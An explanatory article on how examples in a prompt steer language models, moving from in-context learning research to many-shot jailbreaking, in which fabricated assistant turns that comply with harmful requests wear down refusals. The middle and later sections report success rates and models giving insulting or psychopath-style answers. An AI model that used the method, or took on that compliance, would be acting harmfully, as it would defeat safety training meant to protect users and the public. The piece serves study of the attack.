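# How examples in a prompt change a language model's behaviour: few-shot and many-shot manipulation

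## What does it mean to change a model's behaviour through examples?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on its prompt, the text it receives when someone uses it. Few-shot and many-shot manipulation leaves the weights unchanged. Someone puts examples of a behaviour in the prompt, usually questions with their answers, and the model continues in the same manner. Developers routinely do this to get answers in a certain format or tone. Attackers can also use it to get answers that a model would otherwise refuse to give. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues did this with hundreds of examples on models from several companies.

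### From prompt to prediction

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For any run of tokens it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Software picks one, usually a probable one, and adds it to the text, and the model computes a new set of probabilities from the longer text. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 such steps. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step, a decomposition that *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024), a survey, takes as its starting point:

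P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here each w is a token and the upright bar means "given". The context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, limits how much text can appear to the right of the bar. Anything in the window can affect the next token, including instructions, earlier exchanges and the part of the answer the model has already written.

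Patterns in a prompt affect a model's output because of how the model was trained. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model's weights until it predicts text well across an enormous body of mostly human writing. Patterns in human writing tend to continue. A price list that has kept one layout for thirty lines will probably keep it for the thirty-first, and a character who has spoken in dialect for three scenes will probably do so in the fourth. A model that didn't use the earlier lines would predict the later ones badly, so training favours weights that use earlier text to predict what follows.

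Suppose a prompt contains three questions, each with an answer in rhyme. The answer to "What is the capital of France?" is "Paris, built along the Seine, where summers bring both sun and rain." The answer to "How many legs does a spider have?" is "Eight, and every one is thin, for walking on the webs they spin." The answer to "What colour does a copper roof turn?" is "Green, though years may pass before the roof is copper-brown no more." The prompt has no instruction to answer in verse, and it ends with a fourth, unanswered question, "At what temperature does water boil?"

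If the fourth question were asked alone, the model would most likely answer with a plain sentence giving 100 degrees Celsius at sea level. After three couplets, it becomes more likely to write something like "A hundred Celsius will do, for eggs or tea or pots of stew." The probabilities shift token by token. All three earlier answers open with the bare fact, so an opening such as "A hundred" becomes more likely relative to "Water boils at". Once the model has written the first half of the couplet, that text also affects its predictions, and words that rhyme with "do" become more likely. The examples contain nothing about water, so the boiling point itself comes from the weights, and the examples change only the form of the answer. They also share several features (verse, brevity, the fact in first place), and nothing in the prompt shows which of these its writer cared about.

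### Shots and in-context learning

Researchers call each such example a shot or a demonstration. A zero-shot prompt has none, a few-shot prompt has a few, up to a few dozen, and a many-shot prompt has hundreds or more. These terms gained their current use from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3. The paper used "few-shot" more loosely, to mean as many examples as the context window would hold, typically 10 to 100. GPT-3's weights were the same however many examples the prompt contained, but its score on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, rose from 81.5 out of 100 with no examples to 84.0 with one and 85.0 with the few-shot prompt. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores also rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did.

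In this effect, called in-context learning, a model adopts a pattern from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the few-shot prompt as supplying a pattern that maps inputs to outputs, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats in-context learning as a kind of pattern completion. It is less clear whether "learning" is the right word, because a model might work out a new task from the examples or only recognise one it saw in training. The GPT-3 paper deliberately left both possibilities open. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, stresses this because many practitioners use the term as though the model were always learning something new. The rhyming case looks more like recognition, since any large model has already seen couplets in training.

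The effect also lasts only while the examples are in the context window. If the user starts a new conversation without the couplets, the model answers plainly again. In a fine-tuning attack, by contrast, someone retrains the weights to weaken the model's safety training, so the effect carries over to new conversations.

### Safety training and refusals

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it a usable assistant. They typically train it first on sample conversations and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards better replies so that they become more likely. Part of this training, called safety training, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, among other things. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model do what it was trained to refuse. Many-shot jailbreaking does this by placing many fabricated exchanges, in which an assistant complies with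 harmful requests, before the real request.

Safety training and in-context learning both change the probability of the next token. Safety training makes the opening words of a refusal very likely after a harmful request. Earlier exchanges in which the assistant complied make a refusal less likely, because they are evidence that the next reply will comply too. Experiments are needed to find out which effect is stronger, and the result can depend on the number of examples.

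### A chat is one text

Fabricating exchanges is possible because the model receives a chat as one continuous text, even though the user's screen shows separate messages. Role tags in the text show which parts come from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant (the model itself). Most chat models use special tokens as these tags, as *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) explains. The paper gives a harmless example, a conversation about staying hydrated, with markers at the start and end of each turn. It begins with a greeting from the user and one from the assistant, followed by the user's question about how much water to drink and the assistant's advice to drink at least eight glasses a day. For each new reply, the software opens an assistant turn at the end of the text, and the model predicts the words that fill it.

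Nothing in the tagged text proves who wrote it. Someone who controls the text can replace the advice about eight glasses with a couplet and keep the assistant's tag. The model will then predict its next reply from a history in which the assistant talks in verse, just as it would if it had written the couplet itself.

The choice of tag probably matters as well. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that a model learns in training that text under the user's tag may contain anything, including rude words and harmful requests. Text under the assistant's tag is usually the model's own output, which follows the developer's rules. A fabricated reply therefore puts forbidden behaviour under a tag that mostly marked permitted behaviour during training.

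Developers have the most direct control over this text. They reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to another. An API that accepts a conversation history will also accept an invented one. This has ordinary uses, such as resuming yesterday's conversation or showing the model three replies in the house style. Anyone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own machine controls the entire text, including the tags. Consumer chat applications are more restrictive. When Anil and colleagues wrote in 2024, ChatGPT and Claude.ai offered no way to insert a false history, and the standard form of their attack needed API access.

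A user of such an application can still paste a whole dialogue into a single message. The model receives it inside the user's turn, and the speaker names are plain text if the provider removes real role tags from what users type. This gives the user less control over the format, but the dialogue can still create a pattern. Providers would find it hard to forbid this, because it is also how people normally teach a chatbot a task by example.

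*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) studies attacks that escalate turn by turn in a real conversation. The model writes every reply in such a conversation, so it can refuse at any turn. With fabricated exchanges, it can refuse only once, at the end of a history that can be as long as the context window allows.

### How context windows grew

That limit was tight for years. At the start of 2023 a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's post summarising research by Anil and colleagues. By April 2024 some windows held 1,000,000 tokens or more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, lists windows of 100,000 tokens for Claude 2 in July 2023, 200,000 for Claude 2.1 that November, 2 million for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 and 10 million for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025. The longest windows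 grew about thirtyfold a year from mid-2023 to mid-2025.

The leading models of 2026 have mostly stayed near context windows of one million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists 1 million for a model released in September 2026. Many of Google's Gemini models accept 1 million or more, according to Google's *Long context* guide.

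Longer context windows have increased the number of examples that fit in a prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery could reliably fit 49 harmful questions with their answers in a window of 8,192 tokens, or about 170 tokens per pair. At that length, a window of 4,000 tokens would hold about two dozen examples, and an input of 922,000 tokens would hold more than 5,000.

A model may not be able to use all the text that fits in its context window. Epoch AI also estimates the input length up to which a model stays 80% accurate on two long-document tests. Its estimates are about 877,000 tokens for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and under 500 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, whose nominal window is ten times as long as Gemini's. Long inputs can be very useful when a model handles them well. Google Cloud's *Long context* page describes giving Gemini 1.5 a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a Papuan language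 with fewer than 200 speakers, along with a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences. Google says the model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Shortening the window would make many-shot jailbreaking impossible, but it would also rule out uses like this.

### Two ways of measuring the effect

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer, as decided by a stated judge. The judge must be stated because judges differ in what they count as a success. Anil and colleagues used a refusal classifier, a program that detects whether a reply declines the request. Such a program may count a compliant but useless answer as a success. Ackerman and Panickssery had two other language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, label each reply appropriate or inappropriate.

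Negative log-likelihood requires no judge, and the model need not write anything. The researcher fixes an unwanted answer in advance, reads off the probability that the model gives to it, and takes minus the natural logarithm. Lower values mean a likelier answer. With n shots in the prompt, Anil and colleagues compute the average over many questions of

−ln P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)

where each q and a is an example question and its answer, q\* is the final question and a\* is the fixed answer to it. The method works only where the provider reveals the model's probabilities. Google DeepMind's did not, and the team left its models out for that reason.

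The logarithm is useful because it shows changes in very small probabilities. Suppose the unwanted answer is a single word, and a researcher adds examples to the prompt in stages, sampling 100 replies at each stage. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic holds generally.

| Probability of the unwanted answer | Negative log-likelihood | Expected number in 100 replies | Chance that all 100 replies are clean |
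|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.0001 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 50 | practically none |

The unwanted answer becomes a hundred times more likely between the top two rows. The measured success rate will almost certainly be zero in both, but the negative log-likelihood falls from 13.8 to 9.2. For this reason, Anil and colleagues prefer log-probabilities for tracking trends, which can reveal a growing risk of failure before any sampled reply fails.

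Negative log-likelihood is harder to interpret for longer answers. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of one half, the negative log-likelihood is about 139 and the probability of that exact wording is around 1 in 10⁶⁰, even if the model is certain to comply using different words. Values of 100 and more are therefore normal in Anil and colleagues' plots for insulting replies. Ackerman and Panickssery divide by the number of tokens, which would turn 139 into 0.69, so raw figures from the two papers are not comparable. A lower value can also mean that the model has picked up the wording of the examples without becoming more likely to comply. Ackerman and Panickssery call the measure a proxy and check it against judged replies.

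## How do examples change a model's tone, format and apparent character?

Examples usually share several features, as the three rhymed answers did. Researchers can find out which features a model picks up by changing one at a time and measuring how the answers change. The first experiments of this kind, in 2021 and 2022, mostly used classification tasks, because a one-word answer is easy to mark. Later experiments looked at the style of whole replies. Some also tested whether examples can make a polite model rude, or make it fill in a questionnaire the way a psychopath would.

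### Wrong labels

In a typical classification task, the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative. The prompt contains several labelled reviews and ends with an unlabelled one. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a glowing review might be labelled "negative". They put 16 examples in each prompt and used up to 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. The six models they tested ranged from 774 million parameters (weights) to GPT-3's 175 billion.

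The random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, a model could keep most of the benefit it got from correct examples. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of that benefit on multiple-choice questions, although its classification score dropped by nearly 10%.

Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example reviews with random sentences from unrelated text, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most of their set-ups. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that predict a label from the input lost 5 to 16 points. Leaving the labels out lowered scores more than using random words. The examples seem to have supplied the kind of text to expect, the permitted answers and the layout, while the ability to tell a good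 review from a bad one came from pretraining.

Labels can still influence a model's answers. Random labels contradict one another, so they give the model no rival rule to follow. Flipped labels provide one by marking every positive review "negative" and vice versa, and the researcher counts an answer as correct if it follows this inverted rule. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that, in earlier work, models the size of GPT-3 could eventually adopt flipped labels, while smaller ones struggled even with hundreds of examples.

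*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), by contrast, found that even models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels on tasks that require understanding a given text, as did every other model it tested. Size therefore can't be the whole explanation. The choice of labels doesn't explain the difference between the two papers' results either, since these tests used words such as "hate" and "non-hate", whose ordinary meanings are about as strong as those of "positive" and "negative". Both papers support the view that a consistent pattern in the examples can override a model's usual answer, at least in some models.

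### Order and repetition

Reordering the examples can have a larger effect than corrupting their labels. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews in every possible order. Changing the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely above chance, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time.

This is partly because the model tended to repeat the most frequent label in the examples and gave extra weight to the last examples. When three positive reviews were followed by one negative review, nearly 90% of its predictions were negative. In a test of factual recall with four example questions, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should have. The model also favoured words that were common in its pretraining text, such as "America", over rarer words that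 were correct.

Much of the damage was a constant tilt towards one label, and it is possible to measure that tilt by replacing the final review with a meaningless input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would then give each label a probability of 50%. After two example reviews, GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8%. To correct for this, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues choose the label y with the highest value of

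P(y | examples, review) / P(y | examples, "N/A")

Suppose the model gives a real review 58% for "positive" and 42% for "negative". Dividing these by 61.8% and 38.2% gives 0.94 and 1.10, so the answer changes to "negative". This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, applied the same correction and found that accuracy still varied widely with the order of the examples. They also found that a good order for one model may be a bad one for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% on a version about half that size. When they ranked all 24 orders of four reviews by accuracy, the rankings for the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

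These models are now several generations old, but recent work still finds that order matters. *Order Matters* (2025) compares reordering the same examples with choosing different ones, and reports that strong examples often give weak results in a poor order. It also stresses that it is difficult to find an order that works well in general.

Including more examples in a prompt may make a model less sensitive to their order. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found this effect in prompts with many examples, whereas Lu and colleagues had seen no reliable improvement on GPT-2. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) still describes sensitivity to the order and format of examples as an unresolved problem.

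The order of examples probably matters less for changing a model's behaviour than for classification. If every answer in the prompt is rhymed, or every answer is rude, the most frequent behaviour is also the most recent in any order, so the biases towards frequent and recent examples push the model in the same direction.

### Making an untuned model answer like an assistant

A base model, which has only been through pretraining, makes a poor assistant. When asked a question, it may repeat the question, add more questions or ramble. Developers normally fix this with instruction tuning, which is further training on sample instructions and good replies. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tried to get the same result with a 1,011-token prompt containing some general rules for an assistant and three examples.

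They wrote the example answers in the style of ChatGPT. Each answer responds to the question in a friendly tone, gives a detailed explanation, often as a numbered list, and ends with a short summary. One of the three questions asks how to hurt a friend who has stolen money. Its answer consoles the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests better ways to deal with the theft.

Lin and colleagues tested the prompt on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 scored most of the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and depth, and ChatGPT scored the replies to harmful requests for safety. Meta's base model Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 without examples, 3.18 with plainly written examples and 4.33 with the full prompt, while Meta's own chat version averaged 4.47. Mistral 7B scored higher with the prompt (4.63) than with its developer's instruction tuning (4.44). A different set of three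 examples in the same style gave 4.64, so the choice of questions seems to have mattered little.

The prompt also made the base model safer. Llama 2 7B's safety score rose from 1.57 without examples to 4.29 with the three-example prompt, and to 4.97 when Lin and colleagues used eight. Examples in a prompt can therefore make a model behave cautiously even if it has had no safety training. They can also weaken the cautious behaviour of a safety-trained model.

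A comparison of base and tuned models suggests why so few examples were enough. Lin and colleagues took replies from Llama 2's chat version and checked what the base model would have predicted at each token. The chat version's token was the base model's most probable choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The differences were mostly in words that set the tone or signal caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", while the factual content was largely the same.

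On this evidence, tuning mainly changes a model's manner, which examples also convey well. Changing a small share of tokens can still have large consequences. If a reply to a harmful request opens with "sorry" instead of "sure", nearly everything after it will be different.

### How far examples fall short of instruction tuning

Five months later, the method looked weaker on another test. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran Lin and colleagues' prompt on nine base models and compared each with its tuned version. They used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and a follow-up, and each answer is scored from 1 to 10. The tuned version had the higher average in all nine pairs. On the first question alone, the prompted base model scored higher in two pairs, both involving models that Lin and colleagues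 had tested.

The gap was wider on the follow-up question. OpenAI's base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first question with the prompt, against 8.96 for the tuned GPT-4. On the follow-up, it scored 5.04 against 9.03. One likely reason is that all three examples end after a single answer, so the prompt has no example of a longer conversation. Adding a follow-up exchange to each example raised Llama 3.1 8B's second score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73. The same change made almost no difference on Mistral 7B.

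The examples also improve the first answers less than the 2023 results suggest. Lin and colleagues had set the software to pick the most probable token every time and to penalise repetition. With those settings and no prompt, Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first question, and the full prompt raised this only to 7.00. Most of that gain came from the examples, since removing the written rules made no significant difference.

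Adding more high-quality examples helped, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues then used the same question-answer pairs both as examples in a prompt and as training data, with between 3 and 4,000 pairs. With good data, the two methods scored almost the same on the first question. On the second question, training was clearly better, and the prompted model did worse than the base model did without examples. The researchers suggest that the prompted model had adapted too closely to the style of the examples. A model that picks up every regularity in its prompt will also pick up accidental ones, such as every conversation stopping after one answer.

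They also repeated Min and colleagues' experiment on wrong labels, this time with full-length answers. The table gives scores on the first question.

| What the examples contained | Mistral 7B, three examples | Llama 3.1 8B, three examples | Llama 3.1 8B, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.10 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 | 6.98 |
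| The right answers, each under the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same subject area | 6.24 | 6.26 | 5.49 |
| Random answers from other subject areas | 4.13 | 3.73 | 4.36 |
| Questions with the right answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.81 |

With three examples, the answers alone worked nearly as well as complete pairs. The model had no questions to match them to, so it must have been using their style. Mismatched answers, however, did far more damage than the random labels tested in 2022. With six mismatched examples, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell to 2.13, where the minimum is 1. A random label is still a permitted answer to its question, but an essay about solar power under a question about poetry ignores the question, and the model may well continue that pattern.

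### Rude replies

Lin and colleagues used examples to give models a courteous manner they lacked, whereas Anil and colleagues tried to use them to remove one that came from training. They had a model without safety training write insulting answers to 568 harmless questions, such as whether the assistant knows anything about Cantonese opera, and checked by hand that the answers were insulting. They then placed a number of these question-and-answer pairs before another harmless question and sent the text to Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. A safety-trained model has no reason to refuse a harmless question, so the experiment tests tone separately from willingness to help with something harmful.

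It took about 8 examples for Claude 2.0 to insult the user in more than half of its replies, and 256 for the rate to pass 90%. The rate therefore rose by roughly 40 percentage points over five doublings, or about 8 points per doubling. The 256 figure is approximate, because the caption of the graph it comes from gives a span of 205 examples.

The researchers also used Claude 2.0 as the judge, asking it whether any part of each reply was "rude, mean or irreverent". An irreverent joke would count, so the rates probably include some replies that few people would call insults. The scoring is unlikely to explain the overall trend, because the same definition applied at every number of examples.

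The effect persisted when the format of the prompt changed. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant tags, translated the dialogue into another language and replaced the tags with the words "Question" and "Answer". Each change shifted the starting probability of an insulting reply, but the probability still rose at much the same rate as examples were added.

### Answering as a psychopath would

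Anil and colleagues tested character with yes/no questions from a collection that Perez and colleagues had published in 2022. The main set concerns psychopathy. Each example in the prompt pairs a question with the answer that fits the trait, and the model answers the last question. They tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all from 2023. With more than about 128 examples, all five models gave the psychopathic answer close to 100% of the time.

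Claude 2.0 behaved the same way on four more sets, which covered narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for gain), the belief that the ends justify the means, and the wish to acquire resources.

A figure near 100% is weaker evidence of a change in behaviour than the insult result. It does show, for models from four companies, that examples can override a model's usual answer to a question that wasn't among them. For instance, a safety-trained model will normally answer no to an invented question of the same type, such as "Would you lie to a friend to get a better seat at a concert?", but might answer yes after 128 examples.

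The model can give a psychopath's answers without having taken on a psychopath's character. It only has to identify which answer fits the trait, which it can do from pretraining, and then give that answer. Similarly, in the flipped-label task, the model still identifies a good review but writes "negative" after it. If the trait always called for "yes", the model could simply repeat the most frequent answer in its prompt. A questionnaire can rule this out by including enough questions to which a psychopath would say "no", such as "Would you feel guilty afterwards?"

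A model answering at random would give the psychopathic answer to a yes-or-no question about half the time, but would almost never reply to a question about opera with an insult.

A yes/no answer is a model's statement about its own behaviour, and such statements are unreliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how often they, and capable AI assistants in general, would behave in certain ways, then compared the answers with measured behaviour. It concludes that models have "a theory of AI behavior, not a self-model". For harmful behaviours, models gave rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic assistant. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) also reports a gap between what models say about themselves and what they do.

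This work wasn't designed to test the effect of example answers, so it is only indirectly relevant to the psychopathy results. But if a model's ordinary "no" is weak evidence of how it behaves, a "yes" that follows 128 examples of the same answer pattern is even weaker evidence.

### Testing behaviour instead of self-description

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) offers a way to keep the two things apart. It defines a model's stated belief as its answer y to a question x, and its behaviour as the action a that it chooses when it has tools to use. A change caused by the text c in the context window can then show up in either of two places:

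P(y | x) → P(y | x, c)

P(a | x) → P(a | x, c)

A yes/no questionnaire measures only what the model says about itself. To measure how the examples change its behaviour, a researcher could give the model a task in which lying would help it succeed, with and without the examples in its prompt, and count how often it lies.

Another option is to test for a trait with open questions. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), these questions must not ask the model to display the trait. A test for impoliteness would pose an ordinary question, and a judge would decide whether the reply is impolite. The insult experiment comes close to this design, because an insulting reply to a question about opera is itself rude behaviour. It is therefore the better evidence that examples can change what a safety-trained model does, even though it covers only one model and has a lower success rate.

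### More recent evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) replicates the questionnaire result on three sets of questions about harmful traits and adds two sets about harmless ones. The researchers chose sets on which they expected models to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples. The replication confirms that the effect occurs in favourable cases, but it can't show how many character traits are this easy to bring out.

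In these cases 128 examples may be enough because pretraining text contains plenty of callous and manipulative characters, so the model only has to recognise which type the examples show. Text in which "negative" means good is much rarer, which may be why some smaller models fail to adopt flipped labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* describes in-context learning as a change in the model's belief about which concept lies behind the text, with each example adding evidence.

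In both studies the final question was of the same kind as the examples, so the results don't show whether examples of one bad habit can bring out others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites a preprint whose title claims that narrow examples in a prompt can produce "broadly misaligned" models. If that is right, a questionnaire on the same trait as the examples would miss part of the change. To detect the rest, a researcher would have to show the model examples of, say, careless medical advice and then ask it about an unrelated subject.

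## What is the evidence that many examples weaken refusals?

Claude 2.0 began to insult users after a handful of examples, but the questions were harmless, so safety training gave it no reason to refuse them. Harmful requests are a harder test because safety training targets them directly, making a refusal very likely when the prompt contains no examples. Researchers ran this test with up to 20 examples in 2023 and with more than 200 in 2024, and models refused less often both times. There is less evidence on newer models, and it is unclear how many examples were used to produce some of the key figures.

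### Up to 20 examples

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, put 1 to 20 harmful questions, each with a compliant answer, before a harmful request. The examples could be about a different subject from the request, because the aim was to change the model's general willingness to comply. They tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters each (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen) and the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

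The requests came from two collections. AdvBench contains about 500 harmful instructions. HarmBench, a benchmark for comparing jailbreaks, dates from 2024, so the results on it come from a later revision of the 2023 paper. On AdvBench, the researchers used software to search each reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot", and a language model to judge whether the content was harmful. If the two checks disagreed, a person decided. On HarmBench, they used the benchmark's own judge model. They repeated the procedure three times with different examples and averaged the results.

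Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, then on HarmBench. A dash means the examples did not fit in the context window.

| Examples in the prompt | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% / 19% | 0% / 3% | 0% / 9% | 0% / 11% |
| 1 | 8% / 24% | 0% / 19% | 1% / 10% | 0% / 11% |
| 5 | 45% / 59% | 12% / 38% | 43% / 43% | 1% / 12% |
| 10 | 87% / 60% | 58% / 50% | 50% / 46% | 46% / 32% |
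| 15 | 89% / 62% | – | 55% / 53% | 79% / 55% |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81% / 65% |

Five examples had almost no effect on GPT-4, and a test that stopped there would have made it look by far the safest of the four models. With 20 examples, it complied with 81% of the AdvBench requests and 65% of the HarmBench requests. A low attack success rate with a few examples is therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave with more. None of the smaller models reached 65% on HarmBench, but their 4,096-token context windows also left less room for examples.

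GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11% of the HarmBench requests without any examples and to 65% with 20 examples, an increase of 54 percentage points. The AdvBench rates start near zero, but Wei and colleagues also took their example questions from AdvBench, so HarmBench is the more independent test.

They also compared the examples with six other attacks, using success rates that the HarmBench project had published. Some of those attacks use a model's weights to search for text that stops it from refusing, which takes a lot of computation. Across five open models, the examples succeeded 59.8% of the time on average, and the best of the other attacks 58.8%. On GPT-4, the rates were 65% and 43%. Examples written in ordinary language were at least as effective as much more elaborate methods on the models of that time.

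### Hundreds of examples

Going from 15 to 20 examples raised the attack success rate against GPT-4 by only 2 points on AdvBench but by 10 on HarmBench, so it was hard to tell how far the trend would continue. Anil and colleagues tested many more examples on Claude 2.0, which had a context window of 100,000 tokens.

The researchers used a model without safety training to write harmful questions with compliant answers, as they had for the insults, because a safety-trained model would have refused. It generated about 2,500 questions for each of four categories, based on uses that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google prohibit. The researchers read 200 questions from each category to confirm that a direct answer would be harmful, and they used 512 per category in their measurements.

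The categories in the paper's main graph are violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and regulated content, which covers illegal or heavily restricted goods and services. The appendix lists abusive or fraudulent content instead of discrimination, but its table of sample questions includes discrimination, so it is unclear what one of the graph's four lines represents. This doesn't affect the overall result, because success rose with the number of examples in every category.

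Anil and colleagues designed the prompts so that the number of examples was the main thing that changed. They built the longest prompt first and shortened it by removing the earliest examples, so a prompt with 5 examples ended with the same question as one with 256. If the model refused after 5 examples and complied after 256, the difference could not be due to an easier question.

The attack did not work with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256. The share of harmful replies was still rising at the longest prompts, which contained about 70,000 tokens. With 205 examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies to 61% of the requests in the deception category.

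### How far to trust the measurement

The researchers used a refusal classifier to decide which replies counted as harmful. The classifier was Claude 2.0 itself, given a separate few-shot prompt with about 12 labelled examples. It matched the researchers' hand labels on 98% of 2,000 replies.

Errors of that size can't explain the result. Suppose the classifier is wrong about 2% of harmful replies and 2% of refusals, and that the true share of harmful replies is p. The measured share is then

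0.98p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.02 + 0.96p

If 2% of refusals and 2% of compliant responses are mislabelled, a model that never complies will have a measured compliance rate of 2%, and a measured rate of 61% will correspond to a true rate of about 61.5%. The two error rates may differ, but with 98% accuracy overall, neither kind of error is likely to make a rate near zero appear to be above half.

Sampling error is also small by comparison. If all 512 deception questions were used as final questions, the margin of error around 61% is about 4 percentage points either way.

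The 61% figure is good evidence that refusals became less common, but it doesn't measure how many of the answers would have helped someone do harm, because the classifier may also count vague or mistaken answers as harmful.

The test that found no effect at 5 examples could also have missed an early rise, because even if none of 512 replies is harmful, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. The effect of additional examples, measured by negative log-likelihood, follows a smooth power law.

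The researchers found no plateau, but the success rate might have levelled off soon after 70,000 tokens, well short of 100%. The examples seemed to weaken Claude 2.0's refusals less than its politeness. With roughly 200 examples, it insulted users in more than 90% of its replies to harmless questions, while 61% of its replies in the deception category were harmful. Different judges produced the two rates, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

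The token count also helps explain why nobody had seen the effect at this scale before. If the 70,000-token prompts contained 256 examples, each example took up about 270 tokens. A 4,096-token window has room for 15 examples of that length, which is the number Wei and colleagues managed to fit into Vicuna's window.

### Where the two studies disagree

Anil and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training stops the short version of the attack but not the long one. This fits their results on Claude 2.0 but fits the earlier results on GPT-4 less well. OpenAI had given GPT-4 safety training too, yet 10 examples raised the attack's success rate on AdvBench from 0% to 46%.

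The two sets of numbers can't be compared exactly because the models, requests, example answers and judges were different. Still, both GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 refused almost every request after 5 examples and complied with a large share after some larger number. That number seems to vary between models, and there is no good reason to treat any particular prompt length as safe for all of them.

The harmful-request experiment tested only Claude 2.0. For the other four models in the 2024 paper, the main evidence is the yes/no questionnaire on psychopathy, which contains no harmful requests. The earlier study with 20 examples is more direct evidence about refusals by other companies' models, even though its prompts were far shorter.

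### A second test by the same team

Anil and colleagues also tested the attack on HarmBench. A separate group within the team ran this test with its own code and a slightly different attack setup, and the paper calls it an unofficial attempt at replication. The target was again Claude 2.0, which the paper describes as one of the most robust models on the benchmark.

Many-shot jailbreaking had a higher success rate than every other technique in HarmBench, sometimes by a wide margin. Experiments also confirmed that varied examples work better than examples from a narrow range of subjects.

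This replication helps rule out some mistakes. A bug in the original code would probably not have reappeared in code written separately, and a quirk of the generated questions would not have carried over to a public benchmark that other researchers built. The replication didn't add a second model, and it doesn't show whether an outside group would get the same result, since the people who ran it were on the team proposing the attack.

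Anil and colleagues published the work in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Outside experts therefore reviewed the paper, but reviewers do not normally rerun experiments.

### Results from other groups

These figures are out of date. Claude 2.0 dates from 2023, and in the post that accompanied the paper in April 2024, Anil and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had already put defences in place on its own systems and had briefed other developers in advance. The 61% rate describes a model without those defences, so it is not an estimate for a current one.

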